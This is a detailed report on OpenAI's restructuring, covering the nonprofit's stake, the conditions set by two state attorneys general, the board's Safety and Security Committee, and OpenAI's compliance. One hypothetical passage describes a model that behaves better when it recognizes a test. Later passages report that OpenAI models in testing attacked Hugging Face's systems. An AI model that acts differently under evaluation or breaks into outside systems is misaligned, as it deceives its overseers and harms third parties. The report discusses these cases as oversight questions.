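On the other hand, the nonprofit might never have collected the profits above the caps. If the caps had kept OpenAI from raising enough money, a competitor without a charitable owner might have earned those profits instead. A smaller share of a better-funded OpenAI could well be worth more than a larger share of an OpenAI that had fallen behind. This is a reasonable argument for removing the caps, but it doesn't show that 26 percent was fair compensation.

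Some of what the nonprofit gave up has no obvious price. It no longer manages the business directly. It has also lost the right to govern any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI builds, a right Altman described to Congress in 2023. Its board could once decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, which would have ended much of Microsoft's access to the technology. Under the new contract, an independent expert panel must verify any announcement that OpenAI has achieved it, and Microsoft keeps some rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

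### What the stake is worth

The $130 billion figure comes from OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, which was about $500 billion:

$500 billion × 26% = $130 billion

At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same percentage would come to about $222 billion. This is too high, because $122 billion of that valuation was new money. If it all bought new shares, and OpenAI issued no others in the meantime, the 26 percent applies only to the rest:

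($852 billion − $122 billion) × 26% ≈ $190 billion

The Foundation's stake gained about $60 billion on paper in five months. The Foundation probably could not sell anything close to $190 billion of stock without pushing the price down.

The warrant is harder to value because OpenAI didn't say at the time how many shares it covered. On the figures above, the share price had risen by a factor of 1.46 by March 2026, so it would have to rise almost another sevenfold to pass the tenfold mark. The $26.8 billion in share rights on the Foundation's tax filing is presumably the warrant.

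Not for Private Gain also objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for very fast growth. That reward could influence the same directors when they decide whether to delay a model for safety reasons.

The nonprofit's final stake was larger than the one reported at the start of the review. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might get about $30 billion. This was 19 percent of OpenAI at its last completed valuation of $157 billion, but only 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation it was then reportedly seeking. At the October valuation, those percentages would have been worth $96 billion and $44 billion. The increase in the nonprofit's share therefore accounts for between $34 billion and $86 billion of the final $130 billion, and the rest reflects the company's growth.

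The nonprofit was also going to give up control for the $30 billion, but it ended up with $130 billion and kept the power to choose the board. Nobody has shown how much of this improvement came from the attorneys general. On September 11, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would get a stake worth $100 billion, or about 20 percent of the company. Within seven weeks, the stake had grown to 26 percent. The states may have pushed for the increase, or the September figure may have been a rounded minimum.

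### Musk's bid and the price of control

Buyers usually pay extra for control, as Wrigley was ready to do for Hershey. If ordinary shares sell for $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for a majority of them, the extra $3 per share is a control premium. The buyer pays it because a controlling owner can choose the managers, change the strategy or sell the business.

Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit to receive such a premium if it gave up control, and a separate payment for the loss of the profit caps. In its September 2025 letter, it suggested that the states calculate the second payment by estimating what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps still in place and subtracting that from $500 billion. Public Citizen thought the nonprofit should receive at least this difference, which it said could easily exceed the $100 billion then on offer.

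This is the right comparison if removing the caps only moved future profits from the nonprofit to investors. But removing them may also have made the company more valuable by attracting money it could not otherwise have raised. It isn't clear that the nonprofit deserved that entire gain, so the difference might be too high a minimum. The difference is also impossible to observe, because there was no market price for a version of OpenAI that had decided to keep its caps.

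OpenAI argued that it owed no control premium because the nonprofit was keeping control. This is mostly right about the power to choose the board. However, the nonprofit gave up direct management, and investors presumably considered their shares more valuable as a result. A partial loss of control should have some price, even if no single buyer acquires what was lost.

In February 2025, Musk and other investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's position, the only public offer made for it. This was more than three times the $30 billion then under discussion, and the petitioners cited the bid when they asked for a proper valuation.

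The bid made it much harder for the nonprofit's board to accept $30 billion for giving up control. Directors who did so would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they had turned down a public offer three times as large. They could have had good reasons, since a charity doesn't have to sell to the highest bidder if the sale would harm its purpose.

Musk's bid did not establish what the nonprofit's assets were worth. OpenAI's lawyers called it a "sham" and cited a report that he would withdraw it if the company gave up its for-profit plan. That condition suggests he cared at least as much about stopping the restructuring as about buying the assets. The bid may have been too high, either because he was bluffing or because controlling OpenAI would have helped his competing company, xAI. It may also have been too low, as first offers often are.

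Musk's group would also have taken control away from the nonprofit, so its price included a control premium. Its $97.4 billion bid was about 32 percent of the $300 billion at which investors were reportedly about to value OpenAI. The Foundation ended up with 26 percent, a warrant and the right to appoint the board, which looks fairly good compared with Musk's offer. The comparison is of little use for valuing the profits above the caps, because nobody knows how much of his price was for those.

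### What the states have published about the price

Jennings said that fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three aims. Her office's announcement says that the bank Moelis helped to "fully analyze" the transaction, but it gives no range of values, no method and no opinion on the 26 percent stake. None of the eight commitments it lists, which she obtained from OpenAI, sets the size of the stake or the terms of the warrant.

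The California agreement doesn't mention the size of the stake either. It says that Bonta will not object, relying on what OpenAI had told him, "including that the Recapitalization is fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Investment banks use similar language when a board asks them to review a deal, normally to mean that the price falls within a range they consider acceptable. That is a lower standard than the best price the seller could have obtained.

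The wording also makes OpenAI responsible for the claim that the deal was fair. California relied on the company's assurance and did not publish its own finding, so the agreement doesn't help anyone outside the negotiations judge the price.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because a valuation of OpenAI would have to use its private forecasts, which competitors would have liked to see. But without revealing those forecasts, the states could have published the total of the caps, the number of shares under the warrant and the range that Moelis considered fair. An outsider could have used these three figures to roughly check the exchange.

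## What conditions did the two states set, and how do they work?

The two states attached almost the same conditions to the restructuring. The Foundation keeps the power to choose the PBC's directors, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model. Both attorneys general get regular meetings and advance notice of major changes, but neither can veto anything.

California's conditions are in an agreement of 28 numbered paragraphs that its Attorney General signed with OpenAI. The first 21 paragraphs mostly describe how OpenAI will govern itself and what it will report. The rest are mainly contract terms, such as which court hears disputes.

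### The Class N shares

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The board can also remove them, and OpenAI says it can do so "at any time".

However, shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain, the PBC's charter lets them remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They could therefore punish a director who held back a profitable model, but they couldn't install someone more agreeable, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

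The Foundation's ordinary shares matter here, because it can vote them against a removal. Suppose every share has one vote and a removal needs two-thirds of all votes. If f is the Foundation's share of the votes, then

support needed among the other shareholders = (2/3) ÷ (1 − f)

| Foundation's stake | Support needed among the others |
|---|---|
| 26 percent (October 2025) | 90 percent |
| About 22 percent (estimate after March 2026) | 86 percent |
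| 10 percent | 74 percent |
| None | 67 percent |

When the restructuring closed, investors would have needed the votes of Microsoft, which held about 27 percent, to remove a director appointed by the Foundation if the Foundation objected. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, investors could remove its appointees more easily.

Paragraph 7 lists six things the PBC can't do without the Foundation's written approval:

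- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, apart from some Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares

These approval rights mostly stop the PBC from weakening the Foundation's control, and give the Foundation little say in how the PBC does business. The PBC can raise money, sign a military contract or lobby against a safety bill without the Foundation's approval, unless the Foundation's safety committee intervenes. If the Foundation dislikes such a decision, its main remedy is to replace the PBC's directors.

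Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to agree before the chief executive can be dismissed, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, as reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. On a board with eight such directors, six would have to vote for dismissal. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, so the rule could delay a determined Foundation but not stop it. That delay could matter because in 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors needed less than a week to get Altman's dismissal reversed.

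### What directors may consider

Paragraph 8 makes an exception to the PBC directors' usual duty to balance purpose against profit. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's charter, so a director who breaks it violates the charter as well as a promise to California.

The rule clearly forbids a director from approving a release because a delay would cost a billion dollars. But directors can often turn a commercial reason into a reason about the mission. They could argue that a less careful competitor will take the lead if OpenAI waits, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research. Either claim might be true. OpenAI says that under its structure the mission and commercial success "advance together", and a director who believes that could follow the rule faithfully and still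 approve nearly every release.

The rule also applies only to directors. Managers make most decisions about training and testing before any director hears about them, and paragraph 8 does not govern what managers may consider.

Another difficulty is that the mission doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that this will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The Delaware Department of Justice reads the mission as covering safety, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". That reading would help in court, since an attorney general could cite it as the understanding on which Delaware let the deal proceed.

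Paragraph 4 also helps by requiring the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles (separate from the PBC's corporate charter) that commits OpenAI to long-term safety. In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise to assist isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not for Private Gain, it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

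Neither the California agreement nor the PBC's charter defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase either. Paragraph 8 partly clarifies the phrase because it covers every decision the Safety and Security Committee's members make in that role. If the committee takes up an issue, the PBC's directors would struggle to argue that profit was relevant to it.

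It is still unclear whether some cases count as safety issues. A training method that makes a model harder to monitor surely does, and a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking probably does too. A campaign against a safety law may not, although it could affect safety more than any single release.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. Under paragraph 9, it oversees how OpenAI handles safety when developing and deploying models, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

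These are strong powers, but two documents that set their limits are not public. They are the contract and a resolution of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. OpenAI must give California a copy of the contract, but neither OpenAI nor California has to publish it.

Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the PBC's board but lets the chair attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The agreement doesn't require any other member to stay off the PBC's board, so most of the committee could also owe duties to the PBC. It also sets no minimum size for the committee and doesn't guarantee the committee its own staff.

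It is also unclear how much the committee can do before a model is ready for release. The strongest measure in paragraph 11 is halting a release, and the paragraph doesn't mention stopping a training run. That could matter a great deal, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paragraph 9 covers "model development", so the committee can probably insist on safer testing. Whether it could stop an expensive training run over the PBC's objection might depend on the unpublished contract.

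### A model that passes its tests but worries the committee

Suppose the PBC has finished a new model and wants to release it. OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. The policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and the new model falls below all of them. But some committee members have seen evidence that the model behaves better when it seems to recognize a test, and they suspect that the test results understate the danger.

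| Who | What they can do | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's managers | Recommend release | The framework's thresholds, and probably revenue |
| Safety and Security Committee | Ask for more evidence, require safeguards or halt the release | Only the mission |
| The PBC's board | Argue with the committee | Only the mission |
| The Foundation's board | Replace PBC directors, or change the committee | The mission and the Foundation's interests |
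| Attorneys general | Ask questions, and sue if they think directors have breached their duties | The law and OpenAI's promises |
| Shareholders | Vote to remove PBC directors | Anything they like |

If the contract works as paragraph 9 describes, the PBC's board can't lawfully overrule the committee's decision to halt the release. The PBC could still break the contract and go ahead with the release. The Foundation would then have to sue its own company or replace the directors.

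The PBC's supporters would have a better chance with the Foundation's board, since most of its members are also PBC directors. The agreement doesn't stop the board from replacing committee members or narrowing the committee's authority. The board must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its membership. Directors who replaced cautious committee members to sell a profitable model would breach their fiduciary duty, but California would still have to find out and prove their motive.

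If the committee shares the managers' confidence and approves the model, an attorney general who thinks this reckless would have to show that the committee had considered money or ignored its duty. The directors would reply that they had reviewed the model and that it had passed every threshold, and a judge would probably accept that. The existing terms protect a cautious committee much better than they correct a careless one. Not for Private Gain proposes that the states require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes each important decision, which seems a useful addition that would take little effort.

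### Information, staff and separate directors

Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the Foundation the research, AI models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the board could ask for a team of engineers to check the PBC's safety tests, and the PBC would have to provide them. But most of the board's members are also PBC directors, and the board would have to decide to make the request.

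Paragraph 14 limits this overlap only slightly. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this means an existing Foundation director would have to leave the PBC's board. Under Delaware's published summary, the Foundation needs only to have at least two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and a new appointee could satisfy that.

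OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". That concern is reasonable, since two boards that kept disagreeing could leave the company unable to make decisions. Two directors who sit only on the charity's board can't outvote the others, but they can ask awkward questions and contact the attorneys general. They may also be able to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which few people other than a charity's directors can do.

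Under paragraph 17, the PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Delaware law alone doesn't require PBCs to report to the public. But the agreement doesn't specify the report's contents, so OpenAI could satisfy the wording with a list of achievements.

Paragraph 18 requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet California's lawyers every three months. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not require meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members could best explain why a model was or was not held back.

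Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a change to its charter that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

That is only one day more than California's statute gives for a sale of substantially all of a charity's assets. But paragraph 19 has no 75 percent threshold, so it covers changes that might fall outside the statute.

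The PBC would need the Foundation's approval to delete the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, because the rule is in the same article of its charter as the mission. But OpenAI could argue that the list doesn't require it to notify California, since deleting the rule might not count as changing the mission or weakening the Class N shares. It would still have trouble explaining how the deletion was consistent with paragraph 8.

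Under paragraph 20, California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review any change that requires this notice, but not to examine a model. An attorney general who doubts the committee's judgment about a release has to pay for technical advice some other way.

### Where Delaware's statement differs

The Delaware statement follows the California agreement closely. Not For Private Gain found that 19 of California's first 21 paragraphs have a counterpart in Delaware's. The two exceptions are paragraph 1, in which OpenAI promises to keep both headquarters in California, and paragraph 6, which describes charitable assets in the state that benefit its residents. Delaware also didn't ask for notice of a move out of California.

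The headquarters promise is weaker than it sounds, because it is subject to the boards' fiduciary duties and the Foundation's ability to advance its mission. If the directors decided that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that paragraph 1 allowed it, though they would still have to give California 21 days' notice.

California's document is an agreement with OpenAI, while Delaware's is a statement by Attorney General Jennings that she does not object, issued on the condition that OpenAI make these commitments. This difference probably matters little in practice, because if OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings could rely on her duty under *Oberly v. Kirby* to protect the charity's beneficiaries.

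### If the Foundation wanted to give up control

Suppose OpenAI's bankers conclude that investors would pay more for its shares if no charity could interfere with the company. They propose that the Foundation give up its Class N shares for another 5 percent of the PBC's ordinary stock. That stock would be worth about $43 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

1. The Foundation's board decides whether it wants the exchange. Paragraph 2 leaves this choice to the board, but under paragraph 5 its directors must act to further the mission. Those who also sit on the PBC's board would have an obvious conflict of interest.
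2. If the board is in favor, it notifies both attorneys general at least 21 days before it consents, because the exchange would almost certainly count as a change of control. As with other notices to California's attorney general, the clock doesn't start if the notice leaves out material facts.
3. The attorneys general examine the proposal, with experts at the Foundation's expense, and tell the board what they think.
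4. If either attorney general objects and the board won't give way, the state has to sue. The agreement doesn't forbid the exchange, so the lawsuit would have to rest on the directors' duties or the law of charitable trusts.
5. If no judge has intervened when the notice period ends, the exchange can go ahead.

The states would have a good case, since $43 billion could hardly buy back the control the charity had given up. Three weeks should also be long enough to get an emergency order, since Pennsylvania's attorney general got one against the Hershey trustees 12 days after asking. But the agreement requires only notice, not consent, so they would have to persuade a judge.

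After such an exchange, paragraphs 2 and 7 would no longer apply, because they apply only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The other promises would remain in force, but the Foundation could no longer make the PBC keep them. The PBC's shareholders could also delete the rule on safety decisions from its charter without the Foundation's approval.

### Whether a court could enforce the terms

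The California agreement is a signed contract, and its governance terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed". Under paragraph 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves any dispute. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, California could ask a judge to order publication. The case would be easy because anyone can check whether a report exists.

The agreement lists no penalties. California would also struggle to claim damages, since a missing report doesn't cost the state money. A court would probably order OpenAI to do what it had already promised, and punish it only if it disobeyed that order. OpenAI would therefore risk little by being late or doing the minimum, apart from bad publicity and a more suspicious attorney general.

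Many of the promises are about the PBC, but the party to the agreement is the Foundation, whose deputy general counsel signed it. Paragraph 23 limits the terms to the parties, so the PBC could argue that it promised California nothing. The state would then have to sue the Foundation for failing to make the PBC comply, which should work as long as the Foundation controls the PBC's board.

OpenAI could also argue that some of the terms only describe the new structure as it was at the start. The agreement calls them "Representations", a word lawyers usually use for statements of fact, and under paragraph 3 the Foundation's mission stays the same "as of the Recapitalization". This argument would be weak for the terms requiring annual reports and quarterly meetings, which only make sense as continuing duties.

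The vaguer terms would be much harder to enforce. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" that reduce risks to teenagers, a commitment it could satisfy with almost any effort. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether a director's outside interests matter. OpenAI already counts some directors as independent even though their companies do business with it.

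Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the agreement alone, which protects the public if OpenAI changes its mind. But a future attorney general could still release OpenAI from every term with a signature, since paragraph 27 requires no hearing or judge's approval. Pennsylvania's attorney general did something similar with the Hershey agreement in 2003.

Paragraph 28 preserves all of California's other rights, so the state can also sue under laws that carry heavier consequences. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued both the Foundation and the PBC in the same San Francisco court. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to any business.

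### Better or worse than before

The conditions look quite different depending on what they are compared with. This comparison uses Not for Private Gain's November 2025 analysis.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
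| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | How the nonprofit uses its powers, and whether OpenAI keeps its promises |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
| Does the promise to stop and assist a safer project apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a published principle |

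The states mostly defend the outcome by comparing it with the 2024 proposal, and by that standard they did well. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", which the proposal did not. OpenAI goes further, claiming "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It also argues that it needed a simpler structure to raise capital and hire the people its mission depends on.

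The attorneys general were responsible for protecting the rights the charity had held since 2019, so the outcome should be compared with those rights rather than with the 2024 proposal. By that standard, the nonprofit lost formal control over most of the business.

The nonprofit may have lost less in practice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement largely consistent with the old one and noted that the two boards were almost identical. If the nonprofit rarely used its broad powers, narrower powers with written duties attached could be worth more. Not for Private Gain makes a similar point about the attorneys general, who can now oversee less of the business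 but have specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

The Class N shares can also serve a purpose unrelated to safety. Not for Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid. If most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the shares chiefly protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The shares could therefore protect the mission or entrench the people in charge, depending on who sits on the Foundation's board.

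### What a stock market listing would change

O'Brien (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidential SEC paperwork for an IPO but had not decided when to go public. OpenAI was later leaning toward 2027, partly because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarized.

Selling shares to the public wouldn't cancel the Class N shares, and a charity can control a listed company for decades, as Hershey's charitable trust has. A listing doesn't itself require 21 days' notice. But companies usually rewrite their charters when they go public. If the new charter gave other shares a vote in electing directors, the PBC would normally need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to notify both states before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class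 N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

If the PBC issued new shares or the Foundation sold some of its own, the Foundation's stake would shrink and investors could remove directors more easily. A listing would also make the financial effect of safety decisions public. If the committee halted a model and the shares fell by 10 percent that afternoon, every director would know how much the decision had cost shareholders, including the Foundation. The rule on safety decisions forbids the PBC's directors to consider this loss, but they would find it harder to ignore than an estimate in a private report.

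On the other hand, a listing could make the committee's powers public. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. The coalition wants to protect investors, but full disclosure would also protect the Foundation, because investors who had read that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety could hardly claim later that OpenAI had misled them.

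A listing would also let many more people sue over the PBC's public purpose. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders who want to enforce a private PBC's duty to balance profit with its purpose must together own at least 2 percent of its shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, and a few committed donors could buy them. Such suits would still be hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors whose decisions are informed, free of conflicts and not plainly irrational.

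## Has OpenAI kept the conditions?

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has kept most of the conditions. Seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed a second director who sits only on its own board, and its mission still has the wording the states accepted. The most likely breach involves the PBC's first annual report on its mission, which seems to have been due by late October 2026 and does not appear to be public as of early December. Most of the evidence about safety decisions is private.

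### Two assessments by critics

Two groups, both critics of the deal, have publicly assessed OpenAI's record. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 conditions. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, which means it had seen no sign of a breach but usually had no proof of compliance. It rated three as possible breaches and one as partly met, and it could not yet judge the other three. It found no definite breach. The group was looking for breaches, so it probably would have found an obvious one, but it had no way to find a hidden one.

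*OpenAI Report Card*, which a coalition of OpenAI's critics published in October, is harsher and less careful. According to its summary, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the dates given in the report span roughly two years, and the restructuring was only a year old. The conditions also didn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own account of how it has met each condition. When it announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*, it wrote that it had made several changes after talking to the two states and that these changes had made it better.

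Some of the conditions need little discussion:

| Condition | What is publicly known | Not For Private Gain's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | OpenAI is still in San Francisco | Compliant |
| Keep the Foundation's Class N powers | The Foundation still holds the shares | Compliant |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter | It is still on OpenAI's website | Compliant |
| Give notice of major changes | No change that requires notice has come to light | Presumed compliant |
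| Train directors who sit on both boards | Nothing | Presumed compliant |
| Set up three PBC committees of independent directors | OpenAI has not confirmed that they exist | Uncertain |
| Keep reducing risks to teenagers | OpenAI has added protections, which critics call inadequate | Partially compliant |

The last rating may be too strict. The condition is loosely worded and doesn't require the measures to work, so OpenAI probably met it by launching a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, and child safety experts doubt, perhaps rightly, that the new protections work.

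### The new directors

The conditions required at least one Foundation director besides Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, to serve only on the Foundation's board by October 28, 2026. On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

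The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Observing the PBC's meetings shouldn't disqualify him under the condition, because Kolter also has the right to attend them. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that Christiano was joining both boards, which would have left the condition unmet.

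Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's published summary. The word "current" in the California agreement leaves some doubt about whether a newcomer counts, but even the coalition accepts that the appointment met California's condition, so a dispute seems unlikely.

The coalition calls the appointment last-minute and suspects that it was a public relations move, since OpenAI was facing criticism over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The criticism may have influenced the timing. But the Foundation also chose someone much better qualified to question safety decisions than the condition required, since the condition didn't call for any expertise in AI.

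Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Foundation says that in this role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

On July 21, the day it disclosed that its models were behind the attack, OpenAI had added two other directors: David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. They joined both the Foundation's board and the PBC's, which no condition forbade. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the PBC's board. Without the three newcomers, seven of eight would. If Vélez and Vince had joined only the Foundation's board, seven of its eleven directors would sit on both, leaving four with no duties to the PBC.

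### The annual report

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain had found none by September but expected the first soon, because the restructuring closed in late October 2025.

OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover a full calendar year, and so could come out in early 2027. That would be a generous reading of "at least annually", since the PBC would have gone more than 14 months without publishing a report. Other publications don't meet the condition. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described the charity's plans in March, but the condition applies to the company.

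A few months' delay would do little harm in itself, but this is the only condition that requires OpenAI to tell the public regularly how the PBC is serving its mission. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety and security issue, when the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers, and how much money and staff the committee gets. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

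OpenAI could leave all of this out. Ebrahim (2026) points out that a PBC's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. The attorneys general could ask for these topics at one of their regular meetings, but the agreement doesn't entitle them to dictate the contents.

### The wording of the mission

The critics disagree about the mission. The coalition accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from the mission during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain rates the mission condition as met.

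The accusation is based on OpenAI's tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025. But a charity's tax return only summarizes its purpose, and the binding version is in its certificate of incorporation. The mission the states accepted was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2026) used the same wording in its June policy agenda.

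OpenAI therefore seems to have kept this condition. The coalition has a better complaint against the states, which could have insisted on adding safety to the mission but didn't.

Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), citing a job advertisement for a government sales post. This differs from the official mission, which doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself. A company whose only goal was to build AGI would have no reason to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it.

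### Who works for the Safety and Security Committee

The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. There is no public sign that the Foundation has used this right in overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive.

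The committee consists of part-time directors. It had four members when Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's update, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast *OpenAI*, and Christiano has since joined. Whitmer thought the committee had real power but might lack the nerve to use it.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety, so it needs people who can check what the company tells it, though the Foundation doesn't need its own research laboratory.

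Not For Private Gain considers this a possible breach. The agreement doesn't require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although the coalition claims it does. If the Foundation's board never asked for staff, the PBC hasn't broken its promise to provide them. An attorney general would instead have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty of care.

Outside evaluators might partly make up for the lack of staff. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work could help the committee a great deal if they report to it directly, but much less if it sees only what managers pass on.

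### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter was under oath, and his account suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever managers propose. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee is also older than the restructuring, so some delays may have come before the conditions existed. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that the company would find hard to accept.

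The committee's role in the Hugging Face affair is even less clear. OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee its investigation. As of September, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the warning signs before the attack. In late June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

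If the committee knew about these events, it failed to stop a dangerous test. If it didn't know, the company left its safety overseer uninformed, and the Foundation should insist on prompt reports of such incidents.

*Not For Private Gain* also says the attack may show a breach of the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The public evidence gives this little support. The rule binds directors, but employees seem to have made the known decisions, and they could also have made serious mistakes without putting profit first. To prove a breach, a state would need board minutes, messages or testimony showing that directors weighed money against safety.

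OpenAI's written policies have also fallen behind the conditions. As of September, it had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, though the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework therefore doesn't mention that the committee belongs to the Foundation or that the committee can halt a release. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework. The committee has its powers even without the update, but employees who rely on an old policy may not know when to involve it.

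### The charity's money

The conditions set no minimum for the Foundation's grants. In March, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is about half a percent of a stake worth roughly $190 billion. A private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent. The Foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company, but the plan still looks small for a charity whose leaders expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

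Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the charity may pay for things the company should fund. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed through their businesses rather than through charities.

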